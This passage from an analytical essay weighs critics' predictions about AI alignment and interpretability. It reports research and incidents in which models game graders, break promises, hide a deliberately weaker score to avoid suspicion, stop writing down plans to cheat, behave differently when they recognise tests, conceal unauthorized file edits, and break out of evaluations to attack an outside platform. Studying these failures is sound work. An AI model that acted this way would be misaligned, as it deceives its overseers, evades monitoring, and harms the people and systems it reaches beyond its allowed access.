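If a refusal scores 2 points more than a plan for deceiving Mary, the formula gives about an 88 percent chance that people prefer the refusal. In the fourth step, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the earlier network:

value of a reply = score − β × ln(new probability of the reply / old probability of the reply)

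A larger β keeps the network closer to how it wrote before. Without the penalty, it may drift toward strange replies that the reward model scores too highly.

The reward model has to learn any rule about deception from thousands of choices made by raters, because nobody programs one in. Those choices show only what the raters liked, so if raters prefer flattery, the reward model will give flattery a high score.

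*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced a way to train a model using a constitution, a short list of principles that states some of the intended values. The model first answers a harmful request, then criticizes its answer in light of one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers train the network on the rewritten answers. Later, the model compares pairs of replies according to the principles, and its choices replace human judgments of harmfulness in training the reward model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for its priorities.

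The method uses the first two abilities to produce the third. If a model had no usable concept of harm, its criticisms would be close to random, and training on them shouldn't make it less harmful. But the resulting model was less harmful and less evasive than one trained on human ratings of harmfulness. Developers can also write something like "don't be mean-spirited" in a constitution and the model's behavior changes, which resembles what Marcus thought was impossible. The constitution shapes the training data, but unlike a rule in ordinary software, it isn't enforced on the finished network.

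### Behavior in ordinary use

The first good test of Marcus's claims about instructions came within months. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had further trained on human preferences. When the prompt asked for a respectful reply, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

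The model had evidently learned what "respectful" and "toxic" mean in practice, and it could follow instructions to be either. But it had not acquired a preference for respect, so whether it behaved well depended on who was instructing it.

Later training made good behavior the default. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 percent of the time on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.48 percent for GPT-3.5. Marcus had blamed this fault on "the wrong architecture for the problem", but it occurred about nine times less often with no known change to that architecture. Jailbreaks could still elicit toxic text.

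In the Carnegie Council interview, Marcus also cited a test of GPT-3 for mental health support, in which a simulated patient asked whether to commit suicide and the model replied, "I think you should." Marcus said there was no way to build in a check against this, because the model had no representation that a program could search. Developers have since built such checks by training other networks to flag danger in conversations. These checks consist largely of the kind of network Marcus thought could not provide them. They still make mistakes, so he was right to want more caution in medicine.

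Preference training may also explain the evidence that Chomsky and colleagues gave for ChatGPT's moral indifference. When Jeffrey Watumull asked ChatGPT for its own view on making Mars habitable, it replied that as an AI it had no personal perspective. Chomsky and colleagues took this as a lack of intelligence. But they also wrote that its programmers had crudely restricted it from saying anything new about controversial subjects. If so, its refusal to give a view showed what OpenAI had chosen to reward. The conversation couldn't show whether ChatGPT was unable to take a position or had learned not to, but the advice that GPT-4o later gave suggests it had learned not to.

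### When cheating pays

Developers increasingly train models on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This creates a new risk that a model will learn to pursue high grades instead of good solutions. The two goals produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards good solutions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

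Simply telling a model what the grader wants wouldn't work well, because a capable model may recognize a test and choose the answer that looks best. When the researchers tried a direct question about graders and users, one model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. So they changed the models' beliefs by further training:

1. They had a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described what the grader rewards and what another party wants.
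2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't just imitate an example. A model that learned only that the grader likes a certain style might adopt it because it assumes users like it too. Naming two parties with opposite wishes ruled out this innocent explanation.

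In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The researchers tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
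| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with believing that honesty would score well, believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break a promise, and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version. The late version broke the promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so believing that the grader wanted the task finished didn't create the dishonesty. Believing that honesty would score well stopped it. The late version often stated the choice explicitly in its written reasoning, so it understood that it was breaking a promise.

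Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, its choices changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted in the grader's favor by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

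These numbers come from versions of o3 that had no safety training, not from a product that people use. The tests also cover coding and closely related tasks, where training puts the most pressure on a model to score well. But Højmark and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic of similar behavior elsewhere. A Claude Mythos model got hold of a test's correct answers without permission, then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model has to understand the rule very well to hide a violation this way.

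Marcus's experiment with binary numbers explains this behavior better than his essay on harm does. In the experiment, two rules fit the training data equally well and differed only on odd numbers. "Do what the developers want" and "do what the grader rewards" likewise fit the same data until the two conflict. Marcus deserves credit for seeing early that a system can do well in training while following the wrong rule. But his network never learned the right rule, while o3 could describe both rules and still did what the grader rewarded.

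Cheating rates vary widely among finished products. Gray Swan, a security startup, runs AI agents through 25 scenarios and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). In early December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

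Good conduct also seems less of a single trait in models than we expect it to be in people. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, yet it often guesses when it doesn't know a fact. An honest person would probably avoid both cheating and bluffing. A model may learn to bluff on quizzes but not to cheat on tasks if its training rewarded bluffing and discouraged cheating.

Even at a rate of 0.8 percent, an agent that faced 100 such scenarios would have about a 55 percent chance of misbehaving at least once (1 − 0.992^100 ≈ 0.55), assuming the runs are independent. Most everyday tasks offer less temptation to misbehave than safety tests do, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower. It could also be higher if models behave better in scenarios that look like tests.

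### When a narrow lesson spreads

Developers can also make a model behave badly by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. The examples contained no discussion of ethics. Afterward, about 20 percent of the model's answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to programming were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers.

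Then the researchers changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. The assistant's code stayed the same, but this time the bad behavior did not spread.

This is difficult to explain if the model had only learned patterns in code. It seems to have responded to what the code meant in context, whether that was harming a user who didn't know about the flaw or helping a teacher. From the first case, it learned something like "be the kind of assistant that harms people". A system without a general concept of harm could hardly have generalized that way. The model already had the concept, and a few thousand examples trained it to cause harm rather than avoid it.

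Training a model to cheat can have a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues cite research in which models that learned to exploit their tests also behaved worse on unrelated prompts. One partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the test is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to exploit the test, but it is less likely to learn that it is a system that breaks rules. Like the security class, the remedy works by changing what the act means, and it can still have unwanted side effects.

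### Agents that left their tests

Several failures in 2026 affected real companies. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This fits the much milder behavior that Højmark and colleagues measured in July, in matters like quotation marks.

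The critics' explanation fits Anthropic's incidents better. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told that everything was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The models misjudged their situation, which is closer to the lack of common sense that Marcus and Davis worried about. But Anthropic still called the behavior misaligned, because the models didn't take the clues seriously enough.

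Marcus did not expect this kind of behavior. He told The Economist that he did not foresee machines trying to get an "edge" over people, because "they follow the programs that guide them", and he pointed out that calculators had shown no interest in taking over society. The agents of 2026 had not tried to take over society, but they had organized an attack that nobody had programmed.

### Is describing a value the same as having it?

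A critic can grant that models describe values well but argue that this isn't the same as having them. The con artist who understands deception and the late version of o3 both illustrate the difference. A model that keeps its promises only when it predicts that doing so will score well doesn't value promises. On this view, Chomsky and colleagues were right about indifference, even if they chose a poor example.

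This is correct, and it is the best defense of the critics, but defending them this way means giving up the explanation they offered. Marcus and Davis traced the danger to machines' inability to conceive of harm, and thought we "need not fear" the operation of machines with "rich conceptual understanding". Chomsky and colleagues wrote of indifference "born of unintelligence". The model that disguised its stolen answers did not lack intelligence or understanding, and greater understanding helped it cheat.

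A stronger version of the argument for built-in structure doesn't depend on understanding. In ordinary software, a rule controls what the program does. A program with the instruction "never send payments above $500" will not send a payment of $501, whatever the benefit, whereas a network can state the same rule and still break it. Marcus may have had something like the program's built-in rule in mind when he asked for a "validity check".

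Such rules do help, and developers already use them to limit which files an agent can open or which websites it can visit. They work best when a computer can easily tell whether an action breaks the rule, as with "never send payments above $500." A rule such as "never let a human being come to harm" is harder to check because somebody or something has to decide whether a given loan, joke or dose of medicine counts as harm. So far, learned systems are much better at this than explicit programs. A built-in law against harm would therefore depend on a learned model to identify it, and if the rest of the system benefits from fooling that model, the problem of reward-seeking returns.

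A reasonable test of whether a system has a value is whether it keeps to that value when it expects no reward for doing so. The late version of o3 fails this test. It is harder to say whether a model like GPT-6.2 Astra passes, because good behavior in an evaluation could come from good values or from recognizing the evaluation. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model may score very well on alignment evaluations, so a low cheating rate is weaker evidence than it seems. Training against bad behavior may likewise teach the model only what graders reward in that setting.

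### Did GPT-4 refute older fears about values?

In 2023, a different group of pessimists also argued about GPT-4. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of very powerful AI, had long warned that human values are hard to specify. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined someone wishing for their mother to be out of a burning building. A genie that took the wish literally might throw her out, because the wish didn't say she should survive. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, illustrated the problem with the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

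Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made part of this problem much easier. When someone describes an outcome and asks whether it is good, GPT-4 usually answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person would. It also tends to do what people mean, not just what they literally say. Barnett distinguished this from merely understanding values. A system could understand values but withhold or misreport its judgments, whereas GPT-4 gives them openly, in a form developers can use.

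Yudkowsky replied that MIRI had never doubted that a superintelligent machine would understand people. He said the hard part was getting a value into the machine's preferences, not just its predictions. Barnett agreed that GPT-4 doesn't show this part to be easy, but maintained that MIRI had thought both parts were hard. He had good evidence. In a 2017 talk, Soares treated specifying an AI's objective and making the AI pursue it as two separate, important problems. Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to handle language this well so early.

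Another participant in the discussion objected that you can also get a usable judge of outcomes by phoning a stranger to ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this solves alignment. Unlike a stranger, though, a language model can rate millions of replies during training, and *Constitutional AI* had already used such ratings. Barnett was therefore right that a legible judge is valuable. But a network trained against a judge may learn to produce whatever the judge rates highly, as o3 did with its grader. The later evidence supports Yudkowsky's view of which part of the problem was harder.

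MIRI argued in its technical agenda that writing out people's intentions by hand was about as hopeless as writing a rule for recognizing cats, and that machines would have to learn them from data. Marcus and Davis recommended explicit concepts instead. MIRI was right on this point, and the structure-first critics were wrong. Bensinger had also described a genie that "knows but doesn't care", meaning that it understands what its makers want but pursues the objective they gave it. That describes a reward-seeking model far better than the idea of a machine that can't conceptualize harm does. Davis's 2015 idea has partly held up, since a current model could probably identify what Lincoln or Gandhi would have disapproved of, but making sure that the model acts on the answer has proved harder.

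### Verdicts

The verdicts below separate what the critics predicted from why they said it would happen. For prediction 6, a careful reader in 2022 would have expected GPT-4 to give some harmful, biased or untruthful answers, and it did.

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A system that learns only correlations cannot conceptualize harm (Marcus and Davis, 2019) | Failed | Models give moral advice that people rate highly, and generalize from harmful intent |
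| Machines with rich conceptual understanding will remove worries like the paper clip scenario (Marcus and Davis, 2019) | Undecided | Nobody has built such understanding in, but models that learned a great deal of it still cheat |
| Nobody can instruct a learned system not to be mean-spirited (Marcus, 2021) | Failed | InstructGPT responded to requests for respect within months |
| The toxicity of language models will never be solved (Marcus, 2021) | Partly held | Now rare in ordinary use, but people can still provoke it |
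| ChatGPT and its kind are unable to balance creativity with constraint (Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) | Failed | Later models give original advice and usually refuse harmful requests |
| Programmers will continue to struggle with that balance (Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) | Held | No developer has eliminated either harmful answers or needless refusals |
| Moral indifference comes from a lack of intelligence (Chomsky and colleagues, 2023) | Failed | Highly capable models break rules that they can explain |
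| Ethical behavior is not an especially hard problem for AI (Davis, 2015) | Partly held | Moral judgment came fairly easily; good conduct under pressure did not |
| Alignment will remain unsolved, and GPT-4 will not reliably keep to human values (prediction 6) | Held | GPT-4 did not, and much stronger models still cheat |

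## Can people now see inside learned systems?

Marcus's fifth concern in 2018 was that deep learning was "not sufficiently transparent". He pointed out that programmers give variables names like "last_character_typed", while the developers of a neural network can identify a number inside it only by its position, such as a certain unit in a certain layer. He thought this could be a problem in medicine or financial trading, where people want to know how a system reached a decision. He also thought transparency could be crucial for debugging when the network is part of a larger system.

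A network's developers can read every weight and record the activity of every unit while the network answers a question. The hard part is working out what these numbers mean, which is the subject of a field called interpretability. Its researchers have made real progress since 2018, but they can still explain only a small part of what a large model does.

### Asking one question at a time

The simplest method tests whether a network's activity contains one particular piece of information. To build a lie detector, for example, researchers:

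1. collect replies that they know to be honest or deceptive;
2. run the network on each reply and record the activity in one layer, as a list of several thousand numbers;
3. train a very simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds apart from those numbers;
4. try the probe on new replies.

A linear probe multiplies each number h by a weight w and adds up the results, so that deceptive replies get high scores:

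score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + … + b

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, built such probes for the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They set the alarm so that 1 percent of ordinary replies triggered it, and the probes detected 95 to 99 percent of the deceptive ones. Even probes this accurate would be hard to use on a popular product, because if one reply in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false.

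Probes have also produced good evidence that networks can learn more than surface patterns. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the board. Their best probe could read the state of the board from the network's activity with an error rate below 2 percent. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so they also altered the network's internal record of individual squares. The network's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board.

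Linear probes had failed on the same network. They worked once the researcher Neel Nanda used them to test whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A probe tests only for the features researchers choose, and they may not know which features the network uses.

### Splitting activity into features

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. Networks seem to represent far more concepts than they have units, so each unit helps represent many of them. The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of a few "features", each a fixed pattern of activity.

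Suppose a layer has three units and the autoencoder has learned four features:

| Feature | Pattern across the three units |
|---|---|
| Money | (1, 0, 0) |
| Deception | (0, 1, 0) |
| Family | (0, 0, 1) |
| French text | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |

When the network reads a certain sentence, the activity is (1.2, 3, 1.6). There are many exact ways to write this as a sum, including these two:

3 × Deception + 2 × French text = (0, 3, 0) + (1.2, 0, 1.6) = (1.2, 3, 1.6)

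1.2 × Money + 3 × Deception + 1.6 × Family = (1.2, 3, 1.6)

Training penalizes the autoencoder for errors and, in the usual version, for the total strength of the features it uses:

penalty = (size of the error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The error is zero in both cases, but the strengths add up to 5 in the first and 5.8 in the second. Any blend of the two has a total in between, so the autoencoder uses the first description, a deceptive sentence in French. Researchers name the features only after training, by looking at the texts that activate each one.

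In 2024 Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in pictures. When researchers kept this feature strongly active, the model began to output statements that it was the bridge. Other features responded to flattery, deception and security flaws in code. These descriptions are close to the labels Marcus said networks lacked, although people had to add them.

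Google DeepMind's interpretability team then tried to use such features for a practical task, detecting harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike any in the training examples. It published the results in March 2025 under a title that began "Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders". An ordinary linear probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly. Probes limited to a few of the autoencoder's features did clearly worse on unfamiliar requests, and the team gave this line of research a lower priority.

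Thomas Heap and colleagues raised another doubt in 2025 by applying autoencoders to untrained networks with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well as those from trained networks on a standard automatic test of interpretability. A feature that looks meaningful is therefore weak evidence until someone changes it and sees what happens, as Anthropic did with the bridge.

### Tracing a single answer

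Features show what a network represents, but not how it gets from a question to an answer. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which map the route for one prompt. Its researchers:

1. replace the hardest parts of the network to read with a substitute made of features, which gives nearly the same results;
2. run the prompt and note which features are active;
3. calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer;
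4. remove the weak links and group similar features together;
5. go back to the original network, suppress or swap the features that seem important, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, one of the papers that introduced the method, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". They confirmed this short chain of inference by replacing the Texas features with California ones, after which the model answered "Sacramento".

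Another graph showed how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one. It had apparently learned to add separately from learning how people explain addition.

The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, so they make the method look better than it is. Reading one graph could take hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also treat the network's attention as fixed, so they can show that information moved from one word to another but not why the network's attention linked those words.

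Some later work covers more models by focusing on a narrower question. For example, a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues traced a single decision, whether to answer or decline, in ten open models.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Researchers who already know what a network does may see what they expect. A blind audit avoids this. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model even where the reward model was wrong. They gave it invented documents about 52 such errors, such as scoring recipes higher for including chocolate where it doesn't belong. They also trained it not to reveal this behavior.

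Four teams that did not know about the flaw then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed. Sparse autoencoders helped, but searching the training documents did too. The result is therefore better evidence that access to weights and training data helps auditors than that interpretability does.

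*AuditBench*, from 2026, repeated the idea with 56 models that had hidden behaviors, and used an AI agent as the investigator. The agent did best with tools that sent the model many different prompts. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but less. For now, asking a model many good questions is often a better way to find a flaw than reading its internal activity.

### Can you trust what a model writes about its reasoning?

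Current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, but the addition example shows why this may not solve the problem of opacity. A model's account of its reasoning is faithful only if it describes what actually led to the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note claiming that a professor favored answer C. If the model switched to C, it had presumably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned a high score for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole almost every time, but in most of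 the tasks they mentioned it less than 2 percent of the time.

A model can easily use a hint like this without writing anything down. But when a task is too hard to do without written steps, those steps have to contain much of the real reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had great difficulty hiding their intentions from a monitor on such tasks. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested also often wrote openly about breaking its promise.

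Developers can easily ruin a model's written reasoning as a source of information. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model whenever that reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

Developers have begun to combine these methods when they assess models before release, and have learned things that the models' behavior alone would not have shown. In September 2025, Anthropic found representations of being in a test inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that some of its good behavior depended on recognizing tests. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had edited files without permission and kept the changes out of the files' history. Features related to concealment and avoiding suspicion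 were active while it did so.

### How much can anyone explain?

There is no accepted figure for the share of a model's behavior that people can explain. Researchers have measured narrower things:

| What they measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How much of the variation in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet its features reproduce (Anthropic, 2024) | At least 65% |
| How good GPT-4 remains when features replace the activity in one layer (OpenAI, 2024) | About as good as a model trained with a tenth of the computing |
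| How often an 18-layer research model still predicts the same next word when features replace parts of it (Anthropic, 2025) | About half the time |
| How often an attribution graph gives satisfying insight (Anthropic, 2025) | About a quarter of prompts |

The first three rows measure how well features can stand in for the network, not how well people understand those features, so the share that anyone can explain must be smaller. The part the features miss could also include whatever an auditor most needs to know.

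Marcus's concern therefore still holds. He wanted users to be able to understand how a system made a given decision, and a doctor who gets a diagnosis from a language model today still can't reliably find out how the model reached it. But people who look inside a network can now sometimes find more than weights, such as a board, a state or a plan to conceal something.

### Would symbols be easier to read?

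Marcus implied, but did not state, that explicit variables and rules would make a system easier to inspect. He quoted Peter Norvig of Google as saying that machine learning lacked the "transparency and debuggability of classical programming". He also complained that new ways of training networks still left them without explicit variables and brought no advance in interpretability.

People can inspect and correct a small program. If a bank's software refuses John a loan because of a rule about income, an employee can find the rule, see that it applied to John and change it. Nobody can do this with a network's weights. Larger programs are harder to understand. An engineer can read any line of the if-then component that Marcus praised in Claude Code, but predicting what the whole component will do is more difficult.

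Some symbolic proofs are too long for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver, with no neural network, to settle a question about coloring whole numbers with two colors. The proof took up about 200 terabytes, though other programs can check it.

### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises the same problem for a much more important result. Levent Alpöge released it only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with a total of about 17 million lines. Each definition and each step is explicit. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what the volunteers who checked the code had to establish:

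1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

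People had to understand only the theorem's statement, which is a few lines long. Programs checked the proof. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker finished the full proof in under 28 minutes.

Human readers are much further behind. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the ordinary-language version of the proof is about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge's earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. Reading 60,000 pages at 20 pages a day would take over eight years. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

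Mathematicians are already working on this. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide written with the help of three AI systems, and it grew from 164 pages to 265 in a day. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements in classical terms but does not yet prove any of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

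A defender of symbols can fairly say that the proof is unreadable partly because of how Alpöge and Claude wrote it. Alpöge told readers on X that most of it was probably unnecessary, and Rubinstein's page already lists a shortened proof from November 25. McBurnett also relays the mathematician Terence Tao's view that the field should put more effort into giving each result "its right proof rather than its first proof". But if people have to rework the proof afterward, the symbols alone did not make it understandable.

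### Checkable and understandable

A result is checkable if someone can confirm that it meets a stated condition. It is understandable if a person can see why it meets that condition and say what would change if one part were different. The events of autumn 2026 show that a proof can have either property without the other.

On the day Alpöge announced the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, for people to read. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Masullo's draft was easier to read, but only the Lean proof had passed a complete check.

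Having both a written proof and a Lean proof doesn't necessarily help, because the two may not match. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen about OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written proof, so the Lean check did not show that the written argument was correct. Similarly, when a language model gives a clear explanation with a correct answer, the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer.

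How much this matters depends on what a proof is for. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should contain ideas people can grasp and pass on. They point out that a reader who follows a proof has a reason to believe the result without trusting anyone else. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics above all for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability". "Empty" is too harsh on either view, because many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now rely on them. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that a certificate doesn't provide the understanding mathematicians usually want from a proof.

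The structure-first critics' best answer is that being able to check a result is already more than a bare network offers. If Claude had only announced that the hypothesis was true, or had written 60,000 pages in English, nobody could have been confident within a day. With Lean, nobody had to trust Claude, Alpöge or Anthropic. For anyone who mainly wants to know whether a result is right, a check like this may be better than an explanation, because people can find a wrong explanation convincing.

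I think this answer is correct, but it supports a different claim from the one Marcus implied. He was worried about people who want to know how a system reached its decision. Lean checks that the proof is correct but doesn't show how Claude found it, so the network is as opaque as before. Lean also needs an exact statement to check, and nobody has one for what makes a diagnosis good or a loan fair. In such cases, a small set of explicit rules would still be easier to inspect than a network, if the rules could do the job.

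### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is not transparent enough (Marcus, 2018) | Held | Researchers can trace some answers, but most of what a large model does remains unexplained |
| Systems with explicit symbols would be open to inspection (implied by Marcus, 2018) | Partly held | Small programs are, and Lean proofs are fully checkable, but people cannot yet follow the largest ones |

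## How far should the record change trust in architectural arguments about alignment?

A critic's error about mathematics is a reason to trust the same critic less about safety only if the two claims share a premise. Some of the structure-first critics' arguments about alignment depend on the idea that networks cannot understand or reason, and others do not.

### Four arguments from design

The critics reason from a system's design to trouble with alignment in four main ways:

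| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| From understanding | A system without built-in structure cannot understand harm. Nobody can make a system avoid what it does not understand. | Nobody can align such a system |
| From opacity | Nobody can read what a network has learned. Nobody can verify values they cannot read. | Nobody can verify that a network is aligned |
| From explicit values | A network learns whatever fits its training data. A value that nobody states may not be part of that. | Developers must state values explicitly if a system is to obey them |
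| From structured design | People can inspect and constrain explicit rules and models. Systems that people can inspect and constrain are safer. | Structured designs would be safer |

The argument from understanding has lost the most support. Its first premise depends on the claims that learned systems could not reason or form a concept of harm, and those claims have held up poorly. The second premise was always doubtful, since a pressure cooker's valve prevents explosions without understanding them. But a failed premise doesn't prove the conclusion false. If an engineer says a bridge will collapse because its bolts have rusted, and the bolts turn out to be sound, the bridge may still be too weak for its traffic.

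Marcus still uses this argument. In an interview about the attack on Hugging Face, transcribed in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* (Brangham and Norris, 2026), he said you can't tell AI agents not to harm humans or steal credentials "and have them actually understand that stuff". Yet he had just read out a message that one of OpenAI's systems wrote during the attack. The message described using leaked tokens, a kind of access key, against Hugging Face and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Whether or not we call the process behind that sentence understanding, the system identified the most important fact about the attack. Marcus also thought that monitoring software should have acted on the message, which makes sense only if such messages reveal something about what the agents are doing.

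The argument from opacity is much better supported, because networks have stayed largely opaque, as Marcus expected. Its weak point is the second premise. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials show that they are safe enough. Marcus (2026), in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, renews his call for reviews of AI models like those the US Food and Drug Administration carries out for drugs, and these would presumably rely on trials too. But Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that a model, unlike a drug, can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, and that its behavior partly depends on this. No prediction scored so far tests the premise directly, since nobody knows how many models have passed their tests with bad values.

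The evidence on explicit values is mixed. Stating principles in a constitution made Anthropic's models less harmful, as a critic would hope. But networks have also learned many norms that nobody wrote down from raters' choices, and the late version of o3 broke a promise even though it could state the rule against doing so. Writing a value down therefore seems neither necessary for a network to learn it nor enough to make the network obey it. Nobody has tested whether a system whose explicit values directly control its choices would respect something as vague as fairness better than an equally capable trained network does.

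Most of the predictions that bear on structured design are remedy claims, and most of those remain undecided. Hendrix, in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Marcus's hope that general AI would be "like stainless steel", stronger and more reliable than any of its ingredients. Marcus later claimed that Claude Code is neurosymbolic, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face also wrote and ran programs. If using programs as tools makes a system neurosymbolic, then neurosymbolic systems carried out the attack, and those tools made it possible. If it doesn't, Marcus loses much of the credit he claims for Claude Code. He could fairly reply that these systems had the wrong kind of structure, with plenty of tools but no explicit values, but that would mean nobody has yet built the kind of system the argument is about.

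A narrower form of the argument has more support. A reader, Pier76, commented under Marcus's post that ordinary software carries out whatever a language model requests, so developers can check each request at that point. Marcus blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic sandboxing (confining a program so that it can't reach anything outside). These precautions would make sense even if the critics were wrong about everything else, because they don't depend on a theory of what networks understand.

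### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The new odds equal the old odds times the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Every input in this example is invented. Suppose someone starts out 50 percent sure of the critics' theory that reliable intelligence needs built-in structure, so the odds are 1. Two things then happen:

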